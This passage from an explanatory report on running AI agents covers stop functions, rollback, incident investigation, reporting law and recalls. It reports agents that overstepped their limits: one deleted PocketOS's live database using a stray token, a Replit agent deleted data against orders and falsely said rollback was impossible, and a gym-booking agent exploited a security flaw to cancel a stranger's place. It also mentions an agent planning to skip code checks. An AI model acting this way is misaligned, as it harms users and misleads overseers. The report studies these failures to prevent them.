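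The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets rules for algorithmic trading, explicitly requires a stop function. Under Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of trading systems*, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The regulation combines these requirements with checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading and further controls afterwards.

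Trading venues must provide a second way to stop a trading agent. The rules that Better Regulation reproduces require venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, and to be able to suspend a member on their own initiative or at the request of the member or its regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to.

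Much of this would work for agents. A gateway in front of Aldmoor's pumps could reject any change above a certain size, or more than two changes an hour, whatever the agent's reasons. The bank could block the payment agent's account after a call from the finance manager, even if the utility's own systems were not responding. Giving every agent its own identity would match the duty to identify the algorithm behind each order.

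Limits are harder to set for agents than for traders. Every order has a price and a quantity, but an email has no comparable measure of how much harm it could do. A trading firm also sends its orders through a few venues, while an office agent may act through dozens of unrelated services, few of which offer a way to suspend it. And a firm that stops trading mostly hurts itself, while a water company that stops pumping hurts its customers.

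Trading rules also do little to undo completed actions. A firm's stop function can cancel only unexecuted orders. Trading venues must be able to revoke completed trades when their own volatility controls or operating systems malfunction, but Knight's trades came from a fault at the firm itself, and Knight took the loss on the resulting positions.

### Rollback, compensating action and permanent harm

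Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Neither is possible for some kinds of harm.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a supplier's bank details | Rollback to the old details | Payments made in the meantime |
| Paid £18,400 to a fraudster | Compensating action: ask the bank to recover it | The loss, if the fraudster has moved the money |
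| Lowered the water pressure | Compensating action: send a higher setting | The missed dialysis |
| Sent private emails to a stranger | None; the operator can warn the people affected | The disclosure |

If Aldmoor rolls back its billing database to 2 a.m. because the agent went wrong at 10 a.m., it also erases eight hours of correct work. A more precise method uses the log to reverse only the agent's writes. For each write, a program restores the old value if the record still contains the value the agent wrote. If an employee or another program has changed the record since, a person has to decide what to do. This method works only if the log contains the old values, and many logs record only the new ones.

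Reversing a record also does not undo what people did because of it. A customer billed for ten times the usual amount may already have borrowed money to pay.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing routine work in a test environment, it ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. To do this it used a token that Crane had created to manage web domains, which it had found in an unrelated file. Railway, which hosted the database, carried out the command immediately. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

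Press accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost, largely because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

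Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and recovered the database. Crane confirmed the recovery in a later post, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes with the date 27 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, puts it on Sunday the 26th, and time zones may explain the difference. Leib also reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that the data was back within 30 minutes of the two making contact.

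The recovery itself was therefore quick. But Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The wait disrupted the rental firms' Saturday business. An operator should find out beforehand which copies of its data exist, who can restore them and how to reach that person on a weekend. It should also keep one copy with a different company. Google Cloud deleted the systems of the Australian fund in The Pragmatic Engineer's article, but the fund kept its data because it had a backup with a third party.

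The founder and the host disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane complains that all of its tokens carry full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process did not make clear which to choose and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. By both accounts, a customer who wanted to manage domain names ended up with a token that could destroy live data.

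Railway then changed the command. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026), a volume deleted through the programming interface now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for people using the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups. The delay is a better safeguard than an instruction to the agent because it works whatever the agent decides. But it would not help with an archive that nobody opens for a month, and it depends on the agent being unable to shorten it.

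Abdelwahab also observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and may make things worse while trying to fix it. An agent's assessment of what can be recovered is also unreliable. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how a Replit coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database despite an order to change nothing. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

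### The gym-booking case

An agent may also be able to take an action that it cannot reverse. In August 2026 Australian media reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who used an agent built with OpenClaw and running on a Claude model to book gym classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the agent used a security flaw to book classes months beyond the gym's normal limit. Andrew then asked it about moving up a waiting list.

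The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the agent's reports of what it did. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling for the first person on the list, which moved its user, Andrew, from fourth place to third. When Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, the booking system returned an error.

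Axios and The Next Web report that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, but AUSCERT (2026), an Australian computer security team, reports that he asked whether it could. If he only asked a question, he had not authorised any change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the case as an agent achieving the requested result in a way the user had not explicitly approved.

The harm was small and probably not permanent, since the gym's staff could presumably have put the stranger back at the head of the list if somebody told them. But the agent had treated a live cancellation as a test before it knew whether it could restore the place. An operator can prevent this by making the scaffolding confirm, before the first action, that the agent has a reverse action it is allowed to use. If it has none, a person must approve the action.

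### Building undo into agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can often judge an action more easily after seeing its result than before. Its prototype therefore lets the agent act, shows the user what happened and offers to reverse it. The prototype can keep database changes provisional until the user accepts them, save earlier versions of files, and pair a request to a web service with a second request that reverses it. For actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending an email, it limits in advance what the agent can access.

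Longer tasks need several reversals in the right order. Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method for databases in *Sagas* (1987), in which every step *T* has a compensating step *C*. If the task has to be abandoned after step *k*, the system runs:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose Aldmoor's billing agent corrects a meter reading, issues a new bill and collects the payment. To undo all three, the system takes compensating steps in reverse order, refunding the payment, cancelling the bill and then restoring the old reading. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this method to groups of AI agents. The method's weak point is that a compensating step can also fail, as happened with Andrew's agent, so operators need to test these steps as carefully as the original ones.

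Chen and colleagues (2025) built undo into *STRATUS*, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. The agents attempt a repair, check whether the service is in worse condition than before, and reverse the repair if it is. On two sets of test problems, the system succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Undo can thus make an agent more effective as well as safer, because the agent can try a repair without being stuck with a bad result. But the test problems had no real customers, who might act on a wrong result before the agents reverse it.

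When an action can't be undone, an operator can sometimes delay it to allow time to cancel it. Aldmoor's staff take seven minutes to detect a problem and decide to stop the agent, so if the mail server held the agent's emails for ten minutes, staff could usually cancel the harmful ones. Payments can often wait until the end of the day. But a battery that supports an overloaded line has to respond within seconds, so its operator has to rely on limits set beforehand.

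## Finding the cause of a failure and reporting it

After stopping an agent and restoring the service, the operator has to find out why the agent failed, and often has to tell a regulator. Restarting a system or correcting a record during the repair may destroy the evidence.

### The order of an investigation

Aldmoor's engineer should raise the pressure immediately after hearing about the dry taps, but other changes should wait until somebody has copied the evidence: the logs of the agent and the pump controller, the agent's memory and standing instructions, the versions of the model and scaffolding, and everything the tools returned that night. The maintenance record is especially easy to lose, because a clerk will move the misfiled repair to the right district as soon as somebody mentions it. Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026) warns that machines can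 overwrite such records within hours, so the utility should ask the vendor and the model developer that same day to suspend routine deletion.

The investigator then merges the records into one sequence. Clocks on different machines usually differ. If the pump controller's clock is three minutes slow, a change it made at 02:12 is logged at 02:09, before the alarm that led to it. The investigator can measure the difference using events that appear in both logs, such as the arrival of the new setting.

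With the sequence in place, the investigator can test rival causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort them into three kinds. System factors come from how companies trained and built the agent, contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available, and cognitive errors are mistakes such as overlooking something in the text. Each possible cause of Aldmoor's pressure drop would leave different evidence:

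| Possible cause | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| A pipe burst at about the same time | Flow out of the station rises as pressure falls |
| The model overlooked the repair | The repair appears in the text the model received |
| The search missed the repair | The repair is in the maintenance system but not in the search result |
| Somebody tampered with the agent's instructions | The instructions in use at 02:10 differ from the approved copy |

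Testing possible causes one at a time can miss a failure that several of them produce together. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination.

The last step is to separate the trigger from the conditions that let the harm spread. At Aldmoor, the trigger was the agent's lower setting. The conditions included the closed main, the 4.5 bar limit, the one-line approval screen and the lack of a pressure sensor on the hill. For each factor, the investigator asks whether the resident would still have missed dialysis without it, though courts have their own rules for proving causation. Several will turn out to have been necessary, and the trigger may be the least useful one to fix. Correcting the misfiled record would prevent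 only a repeat of this accident, while a sensor on the hill would help with others too.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the failure

An engineer can often reproduce a fault in conventional software by giving it the same input. An agent may act differently the second time, partly because most models choose each word with some randomness. Turning off the randomness does not fully solve the problem with a hosted model, because the supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the servers add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different total and occasionally a different word. The supplier may also have updated the model since the failure, and the agent's surroundings will have changed. Aldmoor's agent, for example, now has another note in its memory, and the crew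 may have reopened the main.

A few normal reruns therefore prove little. If an agent makes the harmful choice with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* reruns all look normal is:

P(no failure in *n* reruns) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent makes a particular choice in one run out of twenty, an investigator who reruns it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that choice. The investigator would need 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

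A better method is to replay only the decisive step. The investigator gives the model the exact text it received that night, with its tools disconnected so that it can't operate the pumps, and repeats this a hundred times. The investigator then adds the missing repair record to the text and runs the same test again. Suppose the model proposes a lower setting 94 times without the record and three times with it. That would be strong evidence that the missing record mattered, provided the model is the same version that ran that night.

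If the supplier has retired that version, the investigator must rely on the recorded inputs and outputs, the pump controller's log and what the engineer saw on the screen. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the agent's written reasoning, which in one test revealed that an OpenAI agent planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They add that training a model against such reasoning can teach it to hide its plans, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence.

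### The air-traffic ground stop

The outages of November 2026 are a good test of how well anyone can establish the cause of a failure. They hit air traffic, email, payroll, banking and an intelligence agency within six days. Officials soon linked some of them to AI, but no investigator has attributed any of them to an AI agent.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, the network that connects US air traffic control became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft between airports. Flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026).

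Officials have established fairly well how the network failed. Equipment was making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identified two possible sources: a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. By 17 November investigators had recreated the event at El Dorado, which can confirm where the failure started, but they still did not know the underlying cause.

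The explanations then changed several times. On the first day, unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop*, 2026). On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns Juniper, which made the new device. HPE's chief executive told a trade publication in November that the device was not a router, and the company has said that it worked as configured, The Straits Times reports. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line (Scripps News, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026).

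In the latest account, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy testified on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, which sent data around in a loop, and that monitoring of the network had been inadequate (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). He conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. The department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, including possible misrepresentations. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs.

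These explanations could all be partly true, since a flawed line, an incompatible pair of devices and a wrong setting can combine. But each company blames somebody else, and none of their explanations is an independent finding. The configuration error at El Dorado is the most likely trigger. Poor monitoring and an old network that one remote site could overwhelm probably let the failure spread. The testimony doesn't explain Amarillo's part.

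AI was an early suspect because on 10 November, three days before the failure, the FAA had extended a new AI system for planning flights and managing traffic to the whole country. Claims Journal reports that officials ruled it out as a cause, and everything they have since described concerns telecoms equipment.

### Microsoft and Workday

Microsoft's email service failed at 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on 12 November and was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft's preliminary report lists three factors, according to Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026): a hidden defect from a fix rolled out to the company's gateway servers in July, a surge of traffic, and a shortage of servers, because nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service for other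 reasons. At its peak, the failure left over 80% of the servers unresponsive. Load tests had missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker hardware.

Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, describes the cause as two bugs, one of which had appeared only the day before. The two descriptions may divide the same events differently, and the final report should settle this. A Microsoft executive said that AI tooling had not caused the outage. Microsoft sells AI tools and has an obvious interest in that answer, but it also gave a specific mechanism that does not require AI.

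Workday, which supplies payroll and staff-management software, had an outage on 13 November. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that services at Workday's disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left the data inconsistent. Hochstein found no public report from Workday and relied on what the company had told customers and journalists, so why the backup site could write to live data is still unknown outside the company. Nothing reported links this outage to AI, but it is a warning to anyone testing a fallback for an agent that the backup's access needs limits too.

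### The banks and the National Security Agency

JPMorgan Chase said a software bug in its on-site hardware caused its trouble on 16 November. The bug delayed payments through Zelle, a US money-transfer service, and caused delays at other banks. The bank saw no evidence of an attack and did not say where the bug came from.

The claim that AI played a part comes from a senator's office and a news report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026) that botched security repairs caused the "banking outages". Forlini's article, *'A failure of implementation'*, also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives had told Congress the same thing. AI models now find software flaws faster than before, and companies hurry to install repairs, called patches, before attackers can use the flaws. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had brought in 1,000 contractors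 to help 3,000 of its own staff repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. A rushed patch is therefore a plausible cause, but no bank has publicly confirmed that one caused its outage.

The evidence is better for the National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified internal network failed on 17 November. Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency described the cause only as "routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a more specific explanation in an interview quoted by Matishak (2026) in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*. He said some systems did not come back up as expected after patches for PHP, a common programming language. By 20 November the agency had mostly returned to normal.

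Matishak (2026) reported on the first day, in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, that one person familiar with the network said it had been unstable for weeks, so the patch may have triggered a failure with older causes. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, also reported that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the PHP flaw, and if people found it, AI may have had no role.

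Clayton suggested a common explanation for the week's outages, that organisations are patching "on much larger scale" than before. This fits the NSA outage and may fit those at the banks, but it does not fit the ground stop, which began with router work. There is also no public evidence that Microsoft's July fix was a response to an AI discovery. Hochstein notes that the NSA's was the only outage that week for which reporters had explicitly described patching work. Hurried patching is still a risk for operators of agents, because the staff who approve a patch may not know which systems it will affect.

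### Cruise's incomplete reports

An operator can understand a failure and still report it badly. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, but its systems did not detect that she was underneath, so it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration discovered the dragging after asking for the video, Claims Journal reports. Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. Later, in a deferred prosecution agreement, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

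California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the accident. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The permits were worth far more to Cruise than the $2 million in federal penalties.

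The regulator could catch the omission because a camera had recorded the event and somebody asked for the recording. The equivalent at Aldmoor would be a regulator requesting the logs, including the controller's, instead of relying on the utility's summary. This works only if the utility has kept the logs.

### Who must report what, and when

Several laws could require a report about an agent's failure. They differ in who must report, what triggers the duty and whether it applies yet.

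| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 2 days for infrastructure disruption; 10 days for a death; usually 15 days otherwise | Infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 |
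| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Operators of essential and important services, to the national cyber security team or authority | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report a month later | In force through national laws, which some countries adopted late |
| EU financial-sector regulation (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms, to their supervisor | Major incident affecting their computer systems | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; later updates | Applies since January 2025 |
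| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since January 2026 |
| US infrastructure incident law (CIRCIA) | Infrastructure operators, to the cyber security agency CISA | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment | Starts when CISA's final rule takes effect |

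Article 73's two-day reporting deadline may not cover disruptions that can be reversed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the trigger as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A five-hour halt to flights is serious, but flights then resume, so a provider could argue that the deadline does not apply. Aldmoor's pressure drop was also reversible. The resident's stay in hospital might still count as serious harm to health, which would give the vendor up to 15 days to report it. The utility would have to tell the vendor first, because only the utility hears from the care home.

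Under Article 73, a provider already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules has to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. This avoids duplicate reports, but the authority that oversees AI may never hear about other failures. Since this summer's amendments, the EU's AI Office also receives some serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73.

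The deadlines are much shorter than an investigation. The contractor gave a cause seventeen days after the ground stop, and two days later the transportation secretary gave a different one. A report due in two days can describe what happened and who is affected, but it can hardly explain the cause. Article 73 therefore allows an incomplete first report. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system, even to fix it, in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

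SB 53 covers few of the failures an infrastructure operator is likely to see. Its definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's files that leads to death or injury, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under this definition. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

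CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, covers only events that jeopardise computer systems "without lawful authority". An agent that lowers the pressure with a valid credential and an engineer's approval probably falls outside that. NIS2 has no such condition, so an operator's own mistakes can be reportable in the EU. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for CIRCIA's final rule and then aimed for May 2026.

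Near misses mostly go unreported. If the dialysis patient had been away that night, the agent would have made the same mistake, and probably no law in the table would have required a report. NIS2 covers incidents that could have caused severe harm, but a dry tap on one floor may not qualify. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely use such reports to detect danger. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A regulator that accepts reports only from companies would miss much of what customers and staff notice.

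### The case for an independent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious air accidents in the United States. It is independent of the FAA and can compel companies to produce evidence. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and claimants cannot use its conclusions in suits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers who know the equipment. Lauren Zabierek, formerly of CISA, told Hanson that software "has no standing equivalent".

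The nearest thing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first members started in 2022. It had no power to compel evidence, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA could assign it a case. It completed three reviews, none of them about an accidental outage. In January 2025, during the board's investigation into Chinese hacking of US telecoms networks, the Trump administration dismissed its members and has not replaced them.

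Two proposals in Congress would create a successor. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November 2026, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey's September proposal would create an independent board with subpoena power. Both have gone to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January.

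The ground stop is a good argument for such a board. The contractor, the manufacturer and the department each have money or reputation at stake, and they disagree about basic facts such as whether L3Harris handed over its test logs. The inspector general can examine the contractor, but the request came from the department whose own supervision is in question. An outside board could have copied the logs on the first day and examined all three parties. The same would apply to an agent's failure, since the operator, vendor and developer usually hold its records and have reasons to blame one another.

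The comparison with aviation has limits. Serious air accidents are rare and leave wreckage, while agents may fail many times a day and leave only records that their owners control. Air accident investigations often take a year or more, and in that time a developer may replace an agent's model several times. Experts are scarce, and many of them work for the companies under investigation. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that the old board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

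These objections are good reasons to limit the board to a few severe or puzzling failures and to have it publish early findings within weeks. They do less to justify letting companies investigate themselves, since the shortage of experts and the conflicts of interest are at least as bad inside one company. Near misses need a different arrangement. US pilots and air traffic controllers can report them confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, and a similar programme could collect reports from people who work with agents.

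Subpoena power seems more important than where the board sits. Without it, a board would depend on the goodwill of the companies that hold the evidence. When the board investigates an agent, the power should cover the model as well as documents, so that a developer has to keep a retired version available until investigators finish testing it.

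## Recalling an agent or model from all its users

Suppose the investigation at Aldmoor Water finds that the sub-agent searches only one maintenance district, and that the vendor has sold the same agent to 200 utilities. Correcting it at Aldmoor leaves the other 199 with the same fault. A recall takes a product that users already have out of service, or repairs it. A withdrawal stops further supply but leaves existing copies in use. An organisation that removes a model only from its own systems does neither, because everybody else keeps using it.

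### The steps of a recall

To recall an agent or model, somebody has to find the defect, find every copy, order or agree on a remedy, apply it, and check that it worked. The difficulty of each step depends on where the software runs.

| Step | Hosted model | Agent software on the operator's machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the defect | Supplier can compare many customers' traffic, within its contracts, but rarely sees the harm | Vendor depends on customers' reports | Anyone can test the files, but nobody collects the failures |
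| Find every copy | Supplier has a list of accounts; resellers know their own customers | Vendor has a list of licences, which may omit test and backup copies | Nobody has a list |
| Order or agree the remedy | One company decides or receives the order | Each operator must agree, unless a contract or law compels it | Each holder decides |
| Apply it | Supplier changes its servers | Each operator installs the update, perhaps at the next maintenance shutdown | Each holder replaces the files; modified versions need their own repair |
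| Check that it worked | Supplier reruns its tests and asks operators about effects | The same, plus proof of installation | An operator can check its own copy; nobody can check them all |

Aldmoor's vendor would probably have most trouble getting the update installed, since some utilities keep their control networks off the internet and update them only a few times a year. A register of every agent's version lets an operator answer a recall notice in minutes. The notice also has to cover the agent's memory and the pump settings, because after an update Aldmoor's agent would still have notes that lower settings worked, and some pumps might still be at settings the faulty version chose.

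### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file made Falcon read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. By the time CrowdStrike withdrew it, some 8.5 million machines had crashed.

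The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet loaded the file. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could fetch a correction. IT staff had to go to these machines and repair them by hand, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. ThinkReliability, a consultancy, estimates that each repair took about 30 minutes. At that rate, repairing all 8.5 million computers would take 4.25 million hours, or roughly 2,400 working years. The real total was smaller because some machines recovered after repeated restarts. Even so, Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days afterwards, and it later sued CrowdStrike.

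CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors (installed copies of Falcon) online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. This figure covers every Windows computer running Falcon, most of which never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair could have been well above 1%.

Customers could at the time delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program but not configuration files of this kind, so ThinkReliability is unfair to partly blame them for letting the software update automatically without testing it first. CrowdStrike could have limited the failure to about 85,000 machines by sending the file to 1% of the computers first and stopping at the first crashes. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when these files arrive.

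### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Carmakers can often repair software over the air, without the owner visiting a garage, but this still counts as a recall under US law. Tesla's December 2023 recall concerned Autopilot, which controls a car's speed and steering but needs an attentive driver. Investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. Tesla filed the recall after discussions with the agency, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The company conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and promised to improve them in an update.

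Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Whether the remedy worked is much less clear. On 25 April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 crashes raised concerns about updated cars. Tesla had said that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. The completion figure counts cars that received the update, so it does not measure how many drivers use the optional part. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency's testers covered the driver-facing camera and found that the update made no difference to when the car's warnings began.

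NHTSA is also asking why Tesla made other, apparently related improvements outside the recall. The question will matter for agents because a vendor that updates its product every week can mix a safety repair with ordinary changes, and nobody can tell which change to test. The agency has apparently not published an outcome, so the inquiry is probably still open more than two and a half years after it began.

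A software recall can also pass this kind of check. In October 2023, Tesla began sending out a software repair for an electrical fault that could disable the power steering in 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, and it recalled the cars in February 2025. According to *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻), NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 because complaints had fallen markedly after the update. Drivers can easily notice and report a loss of power steering, whereas inattention, which the Autopilot remedy was meant to reduce, is much harder to count.

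### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates its own cars, so it can find every copy of its driving software and update it without asking an owner. It has filed at least eight recalls since February 2024. The first covered 444 vehicles and the latest covered 4,488.

| Filed | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck | Software update |
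| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | Cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software update, begun before the filing |
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Software update, finished before the filing |
| May 2026 | Cars could drive into standing water on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, with a permanent fix still to come at the time of filing |
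| June 2026 | Cars had trouble with construction zones | Temporary freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| November 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, finished before the filing |

Waymo's barrier recall followed a federal investigation into 22 reports of unexpected driving, including 17 collisions, according to Stocktwits' *Waymo Recalls Over 1,200 Robotaxis Over Software Issue*. The flooding recall began with a restriction that had reached all 3,791 vehicles by 20 April, before Waymo filed the recall (NHTSA, 2026).

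The school-bus recall reversed the usual order of recall and repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November 2025 and decided on a recall only on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by then. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The district reported five incidents after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

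A recall filed after the repair still puts the defect on the public record and lets the regulator investigate the remedy. NHTSA investigated Waymo's remedy for school bus violations in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March, and notes that the agency has not yet reached a finding.

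A repair can reduce the rate of incidents even if most of them happen after it. If a regulator counts incidents for three months before a repair and eleven months after it, and the repair halves the monthly rate, about 65% of the incidents will still come after the repair. The agency needs a rate, such as violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, and the growth of Waymo's fleet makes a raw count even less informative. Still, halving the rate would be a poor result for a repair meant to make cars stop for children.

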